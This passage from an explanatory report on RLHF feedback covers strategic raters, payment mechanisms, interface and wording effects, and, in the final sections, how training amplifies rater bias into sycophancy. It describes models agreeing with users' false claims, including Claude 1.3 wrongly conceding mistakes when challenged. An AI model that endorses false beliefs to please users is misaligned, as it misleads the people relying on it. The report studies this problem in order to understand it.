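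Following a random rater can also greatly reduce overall welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. In theory there is no limit to this loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that only a limited share of the possible welfare was lost in four datasets of real choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, some were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random. People in that dataset made about 57 comparisons each, which gives an idea of how far existing datasets are from the number of labels per person that the median algorithm would need.

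### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can also make honest reporting a rater's best strategy. The bonuses discussed earlier assume that raters care about money and not about the model, so a rater who wants to steer the model may forgo them. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose charging each rater for the harm her report does to other raters.

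In one example, raters each divide 100% between two answers to show how strongly they favour each. One rater gives the first answer 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The developer takes the lowest figure that anyone gave each answer and rescales the two so that they add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer ends up with about 33%. If the lone rater claims 87% instead of 60%, the first answer ends up with about the 60% she wanted, even if a thousand other raters give it 20%.

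The charge follows the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard design from auction theory. The developer charges each rater the amount by which her participation makes the other raters worse off. Suppose each of the five raters who disagreed about safety warnings loses, in cents, the square of the distance between the result and her ideal. The average of their ideals is then the best result for the group as a whole. Without the rater who wants 8, that average would have been 3.5.

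| Report by the rater who wants 8 | Result | Cost to her of the result | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.4 | 12.96 | 3.24 | 16.20 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 10.24 | 6.76 | 17.00 |

A rater who exaggerates brings the result closer to her ideal, but her charge rises by more than she gains. This is true whatever the other raters report. The group still gets its best result, so charging raters avoids the trade-off in the impossibility theorem.

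However, honest raters have to pay too. The rater who wants 8 owes 3.24 cents for telling the truth, while the one who wants 4 owes 0.04 cents. People with unusual opinions would pay the most, and those who could not afford it might not take part. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the costs through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust raters' pay. Neither works well for ordinary users who click thumbs-up. Charging anonymous users for their influence would be even harder than using contracts or test questions, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes are infeasible for them.

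When a developer can check raters' answers later, it can reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider raters who judge statements about traffic on a particular road, which the developer can later check against sensors in the pavement. The developer then gives more weight in the next round to raters whose reports proved accurate. Hao and Duan prove that raters do best by reporting honestly under this system, and that its average error shrinks towards that of relying on the best rater from the start. Taking the median of the reports does poorly here because it never gives the most accurate rater full weight. The method requires answers that can be checked later, so it doesn't extend to questions such as whether a chatbot should have declined to discuss an election.

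### What people do when they train an AI

These theorems describe raters who act strategically, but don't show that real people do. The best evidence comes from experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair.

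In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people, with offers between $1 and $6. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. Another 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected significantly more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the second group did, and about as many of the fair ones.

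They might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet again, 107 trained one that only other people would meet, and 101 formed a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. They also rejected more $4 offers than the control group did.

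Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might give up less when more money is at stake. But raters often give up even less to steer a model, because pay per label is usually the same whichever answer they choose.

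*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they stood to benefit. When they returned and heard that their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers. If this happens with raters, a developer couldn't restore their ordinary judgment just by telling them that the next batch is not for training.

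The participants' motives are less clear. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the researchers didn't ask about them, and that the experiment may have just brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this in three experiments where the AI was learning how to respond to proposals. To earn the most money, participants should have accepted low offers, which paid them at once and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

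That only slightly weakens the case for how the theorems model raters. Strategyproofness protects against misreports whatever the rater's goal is, including making the AI fairer. But people who act on intuition won't necessarily find the clever misreports in the proofs, such as pretending to strongly prefer bullet points. They seem more likely to push openly for what they think is right.

### Who changes after reading the disclosure

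In the earlier experiments, people saw repeated on-screen reminders that they were training an AI, but consent forms are easier to ignore. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI for future participants, and offered some of them information on how the training would work. Most opted in, but most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed disclosure produced about the same reading times and the same change in behaviour as a brief one.

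Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure alters the data only when people engage with it. That seems plausible, but participants in the first experiment chose whether to read the disclosure, and people who care about fairness may be more curious about what an AI will learn from them. Some of the difference between readers and non-readers could therefore have existed beforehand.

Honest disclosure is supposed to make the labels legitimate, but it can also change them. The dataset mixes people who read the disclosure with people who didn't. If 20% read it and reading makes them 15 percentage points more likely to reject an unfair offer, the overall rejection rate rises by 3 points. A developer who later got more people to read it would see the rate rise further, and could mistake this for a change in what the public wants.

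### From bargaining to rating text

Playing an ultimatum game differs greatly from comparing two chatbot answers. A player's choice affects both what she earns now and what the AI learns, whereas a rater's choice affects only what the AI learns, because the rater is already being asked which answer is better. Paid raters also generally know that their work trains a model. Any effect of knowing this could therefore already be present in all their labels, and there may be no labels made without that knowledge to compare them with.

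Fairness is also an unusually widely shared value. Nearly everyone who changed their behavior in the game pushed in the same direction, which made the effect easy to detect. On a political question, raters may push in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out, unless one side is larger or more determined. Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from them, and may have thought they had much more influence than one rater among thousands would have.

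Evidence from outside the laboratory is less controlled but involves behaviour closer to rating text. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours of its launch. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews studies of TikTok users who follow, like and share videos to shape their own feeds. Some also try to change what other people see, to counter what they regard as the suppression of marginalised groups. Liking a video is similar to giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, so it is reasonable to expect some chatbot users to use their ratings in the same way.

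These studies make it likely that some raters change their answers because a model will learn from them. They don't show how often this happens when people rate text or how much it changes the labels. A developer could find out by telling a random half of raters that their ratings will train a model and the other half that their ratings will only be used to evaluate one, as long as both statements are true. Each rater should see only one condition, because the effect persisted in the 2024 experiments.

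### Distortion or legitimate influence

Whether steering is a fault depends on what the raters are there to do. If they are there to apply the designers' judgment to more cases, a rater who labels to promote her own cause distorts the data, even if her cause is better than the company's policy. She can object to the policy openly, but a false label hides her disagreement from the people who could act on it. Steering is also a fault when raters are there to supply facts. Someone who marks a correct medication dose as wrong because she distrusts the manufacturer makes the data worse.

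When raters speak for a community, whose behaviour is most informative depends on what the developer wants to know. The players in the control group who accepted low offers may be the better guide to how people bargain when a few cents are at stake. But if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should treat them, the players who knew they were training one may be more informative. Treiman and colleagues tend to call those players' behaviour a bias, which assumes the developer wants to know how people act when they aren't training an AI.

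Raters with the authority to decide are supposed to influence the model. The five-rater example shows how to separate this influence from distortion. Without the rater who wants 8, the average would be 3.5. Her honest report raises it to 4.4, and those 0.9 points are her fair share under the group's rule. She gains a further 0.4 points by reporting 10, which is unfair to the raters who told the truth. A strategyproof rule removes only the gain from misreporting. Under the median, for example, her honest report still moves the result from 3.5 to 4.

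People with mild preferences can exaggerate as easily as people with strong ones, so exaggeration gives more influence to raters who are willing to do it rather than to those who care most. Asking raters how strongly they feel has the same weakness if they can choose the top of the scale without penalty. One could still defend exaggeration as the only way for a minority to show how much it cares when raters can choose only A or B. In the example of the 40% who badly want safety warnings, their preference has no effect under a majority vote, and total reward falls.

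Strategyproofness also doesn't control who takes part. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, ordinary RLHF already weights people differently through the choice of who enters the pool of raters. A campaign that persuades thousands of supporters to rate a chatbot's political answers could shift the model without any dishonest labels. One person with fifty accounts could do the same, because a median would count her rating fifty times. To prevent this, the developer has to know who the raters are and limit how much each of them counts, which is difficult when the feedback comes from anonymous clicks.

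## Interface design and question wording

Interface design and question wording can affect the feedback of even careful, honest raters who have no cause to promote. Whoever designs the task decides whether raters score each answer or pick the better of two, which answer they see first, and how the question is worded. Researchers can measure the effect of one of these decisions by changing it while keeping the answers being rated the same.

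### Scores and direct comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of collecting human judgments of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In one task, people scored single answers from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, and checked whether the two methods agreed on 500 pairs.

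| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer scores higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer scores higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

When people judged the answers, scoring and comparison gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its tables list that figure for GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs. Most of the disagreement came from the 45.0% of pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs.

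The rating scale probably caused many of the ties. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and a large share of them got the maximum of 7, so two answers of different quality could both get the top score. A direct comparison lets a rater separate them. It is harder to explain the reversals this way. When both methods picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

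Switching between scores and comparisons may not cause all of this disagreement, because people also disagree when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, the two methods agree on 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of pairs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority of three varies less than one person, but they give little reason to think that scores and comparisons differ more than two people using the same method do. To isolate the effect of the method, the same people would have to judge each pair twice by one method and once by the other.

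When the researchers asked people to explain some of the conflicting judgments, people who compared answers cited different qualities from those who scored them. For one pair of answers, those who compared them preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who scored them marked the denser one down for being dense and for straying from the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which dense answers score higher and accurate ones win comparisons, so it's unclear which method favours density.

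The choice of method also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the increase in win rate over Alpaca's ordinary answers.

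| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons leads by 5.9 points under direct comparison but trails by 0.7 under scoring, a gap too small to matter with 553 prompts. Changing the evaluation method therefore erased the lead but did not clearly reverse it. Even so, a company that used only direct comparison would have reached a different conclusion from one that used only scoring.

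### Steering raters towards a formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to shift people's answers, using the driving game described earlier. The vehicle loses one point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. All participants learned these rules first, so that they had the same objective.

The two formulas can rank the same pair of routes differently. Suppose both routes start ten moves from the goal and last three moves. One picks up two coins but ends 13 moves from the goal. The other heads straight for the goal, picks up no coins and ends seven moves away. The coin route has earned more so far (−1 point versus −3), but if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, the coin route finishes with 36 points and the direct route with 40. A rater who counts the points earned so far prefers the coin route, while one who judges how well the driver played prefers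 the direct route.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significant |

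Seeing the displayed figures changed people's answers, even though nobody had told them to use the figures. But people don't always follow a displayed number. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small study in which five volunteers saw each clip's computed score above it, as an aid for close calls. In some comparisons most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because movement that scores well can still look clumsy.

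The reworded questions matter most in practice, because any developer can change a question for free. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards judging the quality of play.

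In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the question significantly shifted their answers towards the quality of the decisions. Rewording a question can evidently change answers in a direction its author didn't intend.

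These experiments are small, and the significance tests treat each label as a separate observation. Ten people who label 50 pairs each supply 500 labels, but one person with an unusual habit affects 50 of them, so the tests overstate the strength of the evidence. In the training experiment, the researchers also adapted the question to the formula, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the training alone. Labels that fit the formula better didn't always produce a better driver. When people had learned to count points, the reward functions fitted to their labels performed comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a weakness of the point-counting formula.

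The specific formulas matter less for chatbots. In most chatbot training, people evaluate single answers rather than sequences of moves, and the formulas largely coincide for single answers.

### Different questions about the same text

When people compare texts, changing the question can reverse most of the results. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted an advertisement at four different places in a chatbot's answer and asked raters six questions about each pair of versions. Leaving out ties, the version raters preferred overall was also the one they found more natural 97% of the time, but it was the one with the more noticeable advertisement only 30% of the time.

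Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a similar split between which answers people preferred and which seemed authentic. People preferred AI-written answers, edited to explain less, over real answers from online platforms in 67.4% of comparisons, yet they more often judged the real answers to be human-written. A rater who takes "better" to mean "more authentic" could therefore choose a different answer from one who takes it to mean "more enjoyable to read", even if they agree on which answer is more authentic and which is more enjoyable.

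### The same comparisons with a label

Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a label to the screen while keeping the question the same. Raters judged 1,548 pairs of versions, drawn from 258 conversations, once with the advertisement unmarked and once with the word "Sponsored" in front of it. The conversations, answers, advertisements and positions were identical. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for ties to estimate each position's share of overall preference.

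| Position of the advertisement | No label | "Sponsored" label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People liked the advertisement best late in the answer when the label was absent, and at the end when it was present. In the fitted shares, the late position beats the end position in about 56% of decided comparisons without the label and about 41% with it. The paper is inconsistent about the number of raters, since it describes recruiting 12 but profiles about 30 in each condition. The pattern is still stable when the researchers split the conversations into random halves.

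A screen that labels a sentence as an advertisement gives readers information that the unlabeled screen doesn't. They learn that someone paid for the sentence, which is a good reason to want it kept apart from the advice. A difference in answers between the two screens is therefore not a framing effect, and it doesn't show that either set of answers is biased. A developer that labels its advertisements should collect preferences with the label shown, because averaging the two sets would describe a product that labels only half its advertisements.

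An invariance test therefore has to start with a judgment about whether the two versions mean the same thing to a rater.

### Order, scales, ties and time

People seem fairly resistant to order bias when they compare two texts. In *LLMAdBench*, they chose the left version in 51% of decided comparisons, both with and without the label. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

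AI judges do much worse. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer over 60% of the time. When Ai and colleagues swapped the two versions, eight leading models changed their verdicts in 31% of cases on average. A developer that replaces human raters with AI can't assume that an interface that worked well for people will work well for the model. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of AI annotators, reports that the effects of task design on people don't predict its effects on models, and that the effects on models vary in size and direction from one model to another.

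An even split over a whole dataset also shows only that raters had no strong shared lean to one side. If they favored the left answer when the answers were long and the right answer when they were short, the total could still come to 50%. To find such a pattern, a developer would have to compare the two display orders within each type of pair.

The type of scale seems to matter less once several people have rated each item. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had people judge how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, using a seven-point scale, a slider or a blank line to click on. Some answered a single question, and others used separate scales for positive and negative feelings. Ten people rated each review in each of the six formats.

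| Format | Reliability of one rating | Correlation with the reviewers' own star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven points, one question | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider, one question | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Blank line, one question | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Seven points, two questions | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, two questions | 0.65 | 0.879 |

Single ratings were noisier with the blank line than with the slider, but the correlations with the star ratings barely differed. This suggests that the format mostly added random error. Two questions with seven-point scales did worst on both measures. Reviews are easy to rate, however, because reviewers usually make their feelings plain, so the result may not carry over to questions on which raters have no firm view. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared several screen designs for labelling tweets and found that the design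 affected how well models trained on the labels performed.

Whether to let raters call a tie is a hard choice, because a developer who allows ties must decide how to count them. Suppose 45 raters choose A, 35 choose B and 20 call a tie. A's share is 56% if the developer drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a vote, and 45% if ties count against A. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, and ties were more common when the two models were close. Counting these ties differently didn't change the paper's main conclusion that close pairs require thousands of judgments.

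*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties express real indifference, which differs from disagreement between raters. Forced choices hide this difference. They will split about evenly if nobody cares which of two cocktail recipes they get, but also if half the raters strongly favour one answer on abortion and half the other. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two options equal scores, although a developer would want to treat the cases very differently.

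A tie button lets raters avoid hard choices. *GenArena* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that compared images. On pairs where people had seen a difference, the judge was right 54.9% of the time when it could declare a tie and 83.9% when it had to choose. This comparison favours forced choice because it excludes pairs that people had called equal, on which a forced choice is always wrong. Human raters in a hurry may also overuse the button, but this experiment didn't measure how often.

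Time limits have received the least attention. Ghafouri and colleagues plausibly claim that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they don't test this, and none of the experiments above varied the time allowed. A developer could test the claim by giving a random half of its raters twice as long and paying them for the extra time.

### The argument that no neutral interface exists

A sceptic could argue that the search for a better interface is hopeless because no answer is free of framing. Every rating task needs some order, wording and scale, these affect people's answers, and no version of the task has a special claim to reveal what people really prefer.

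Every feedback task needs a layout and a question. A thumbs-up button avoids left-right position effects because the rater sees only one answer, but she then judges that answer against whatever she remembers or expects. Designers must choose the wording of even a plain question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose "Which path do you prefer?" for their control group to reduce influence, but the control group in their first experiment had answered "Which shows better behavior?"

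Only some features of the interface and wording affect raters' answers, and only for some pairs. Moving an answer from left to right barely changed people's choices overall. Bansal and colleagues found that scores and comparisons tended to agree when one answer was clearly better and to conflict when the two were close. Every question has to be presented in some way, but it doesn't follow that every answer depends on the presentation. If a rater would choose the same answer in either order, on any reasonable scale and under any fair wording, her choice doesn't depend on how the question was presented.

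Whether one version of a question or screen is the right one depends on what the labels are for. If raters are applying the designers' judgment to more cases, the designers can say which question they meant. If the question has a correct answer, such as a medication dose, the best screen is the one on which the most raters find it. If users will see a "Sponsored" label, the version that shows raters the label is better. Some versions, such as a leading question or a screen that hides half of one answer, are never the right one.

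The claim that asking a question helps form the answer is strongest where raters speak for a community about its values and have no settled view beforehand. Slovic's work on constructed preferences implies that these raters may have no existing preference for a better question to reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude the same about much of what developers want to know, and describe human values as a moving target partly formed by asking about them. For those questions, the sceptic is right that no single frame gives the true answer. But some answers may still hold across frames, and a developer can find out which ones vary.

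### Replacing neutrality with invariance

The most useful approach is to look for answers that stay the same across different versions of an interface or question, rather than search for a neutral version. Suppose response A beats response B 64% of the time when A appears on the left and 48% when it appears on the right. A developer who always put A on the right would record a narrow win for B. A developer who randomised the order would record (64 + 48)/2 = 56% for A, and could also see that position makes a difference of 16 percentage points.

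Randomising the order of the answers stops position from favouring either one, but it doesn't remove the raters who choose by position. The simplest explanation of these figures is that there are three kinds of rater.

| Raters | Share | Choice when A is on the left | Choice when A is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A in either position | 48% | A | A |
| Prefer B in either position | 36% | B | B |
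| Choose whatever is on the left | 16% | A | B |
| Total for A | | 64% | 48% |

The 56% therefore includes eight points from people who would have picked whichever option was on the left. Reporting that 48% prefer A, 36% prefer B and 16% pick whichever is on the left would be more informative than the average. But the averages alone can't prove this breakdown, since some raters might favour the right and partly cancel out a larger group that favours the left. The developer would have to show both orders to the same people to count the groups directly.

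The developer also needs enough labels to detect the gap. The 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points with 500 labels in each order, but with 50 in each the margin grows to about 19 points, and the gap could easily be luck. Few developers collect even 50 labels on a single pair, so most have to pool many pairs and look for an average effect.

Equal weights make sense for position because two answers can be shown in only two orders, and neither order means anything. The same reasoning doesn't apply to wording, such as when a developer tries three questions on the same pair of answers.

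| Question | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62% |
| Which answer would you rather receive? | 55% |
| Which answer serves the user better in the long run? | 41% |

A averages 52.7% across the three questions, so A wins. If the developer adds a fourth question that only rephrases the one about the long run, and A again gets 41%, its average falls to 49.8% and B wins. The result changes because the developer counted one idea twice, even though the raters' opinions stayed the same.

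There is no complete list of wordings from which to draw a fair sample, and no obvious rule for deciding when two wordings are different enough to count separately. A language model could generate a hundred paraphrases, but the sample would reflect the phrasings that model tends to produce. The wordings users choose when they describe a good answer might be a better source, though the developer would have to decide which users to ask.

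A developer can avoid the problem of averaging by reporting the range. Here A's share runs from 41% to 62%, so the preference depends on the question. If A had won under all three wordings, the developer could call the preference stable across those wordings. Reporting the range leaves some pairs without a winner, and the developer then has to drop them, train on them as ties, or choose one question and defend the choice. The last question also may not be equivalent to the others, because an answer can be more helpful today and worse in the long run.

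Ratings that stay the same when the presentation changes can still be inaccurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the positions of the possible scores made AI judges less biased, but improved agreement with people only for judges that were strongly biased to begin with.

### What the tests can miss

Ghafouri and colleagues match different checks to different problems. The table adds the main blind spot of each.

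| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same item again in a later session | Answers with no settled opinion behind them | Any habit or misreading that the rater repeats |
| The same content in different words | Preferences that people build from the wording | Wordings that nobody tried |
| Randomised order | Raters who take the first acceptable answer to save effort | Leans that cancel out across different kinds of pairs |

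Repeating an item shows whether one version of a task gets consistent answers, but not how those answers would change under another version. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* distinguishes reliability from sensitivity to design, and adds that comparing two designs can reveal sensitivity but can't show its full range.

Repeats are still essential for interpreting the other tests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Suppose a developer rewords a question and 35% of choices change. If about 32% would have changed anyway, the new wording explains very little of the change. The inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found between similar prompts need the same correction. A proper test repeats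 some items word for word and rewords others, both after the same interval, and compares how often choices change in each group.

It should also compare the group averages, to see whether the changes lean one way, as they did for the reactor prompts.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with unstable answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that choices marked "slightly better" were less stable than those marked "much better", and used only the "much better" choices to test models. This makes the test less noisy but limits it to pairs where people have strong preferences, so a model could do well on it and still handle closer cases badly.

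All three tests miss the raters described earlier who consistently give a word like "helpful" their own meaning. To find them, a developer could ask raters to explain the question in their own words. With enough data, the developer could also look for groups of raters who agree on most items but disagree on those that use a particular term.

Changing the interface or question wording cannot reveal an error that raters make in every version. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one whichever side of the screen it appears on, whether they use a slider or a seven-point scale, and under every question wording the developer tries. Because this error comes from how the answer is written, the developer would have to vary the answer itself to detect it.

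## When the model being rated influences the rater

Pay rules and screen layouts stay the same until somebody changes them, but the answers that raters judge change with every round of training. Even if a developer recruits careful raters, pays them properly and randomises the order of the answers, training will produce more of whatever those raters approve of, including answers they approve of by mistake.

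### From a slight lean to a habit

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. When raters compare one reply of each kind, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If optimisation is exact, it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

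| Penalty λ | Odds of agreement multiply by | Replies that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

In this example, a slight preference for agreement among raters, 55 to 45, is enough, because optimisation responds to the score gap and can keep increasing agreement for as long as the penalty allows. The effect also builds over repeated rounds. If λ is 1 and each round starts from the model that the last one produced, agreement rises to 34%, 39% and then 44%, while the raters' preference stays at 55%. The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone, or to anything else that raters slightly favour and the model can vary.

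### When rater bias becomes sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general conditions. They consider prompts that state or imply a false belief, and set A = 1 if a reply endorses the belief and A = 0 if it doesn't. A model's sycophancy is its average A over such prompts. On any one prompt, exact optimisation changes that average by

Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

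where r is the reward and both the covariance and the average E run over the starting model's replies. In words, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high scores. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of replies that agreed at the start. A model that almost never endorses the false belief therefore gives optimisation little to amplify.

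Under light optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. To trace that gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply, and define the bias statistic

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies get the higher average score whenever B is above zero, and only then. If it fits them roughly, B has to clear a margin that grows with the misfit.

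B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose they prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, yet B is about −0.09 because the one near-unanimous rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. Light optimisation would then reduce sycophancy.

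Strong optimisation can reverse this kind of result. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0, while 95% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the remaining 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing replies score lower on average, so a developer who checked only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. Under weak optimisation (λ = 10), agreement does fall slightly, from 30% to 29%. Under strong optimisation (λ = 1), it rises to 40% because the charming replies become much more common.

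This bias favours whatever the user believes rather than one side of a debate, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still teach a model to agree with each of them.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models have this tilt. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicted, choosing from more replies made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on prompts with the tilt and more truthful on the others. The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, so whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on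 the mix of prompts and on how strong each tilt is.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. Raters may find a supportive reply nicer even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and mark the correction as wrong. They conjecture that the second effect makes sycophancy worse when people rate replies to their own messages, as ordinary users do when they click thumbs-up. Nobody has tested this directly.

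### How much raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then predicted raters' choices from those features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

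When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Assistants of the time readily gave in to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it.

However, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and a feature such as "matches the user's beliefs" doesn't distinguish this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader on three datasets of human choices to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a test set, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

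| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

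Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the popular account that raters just like flattery. Chatbot Arena, at +23.4, is a serious exception. Its voters judge replies to their own messages, which fits the conjecture about self-rating, but the three datasets differ in so many other ways that comparing them hardly tests that conjecture.

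Even a weak preference can matter, though. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the opening example, with λ at 0.1, even a 52% win rate would raise agreement with the false claim from 30% to roughly half. These percentages cover both true and false claims, so they only illustrate the scale of the effect. But a reward model may not distinguish true claims from false ones either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing earns reward.

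### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

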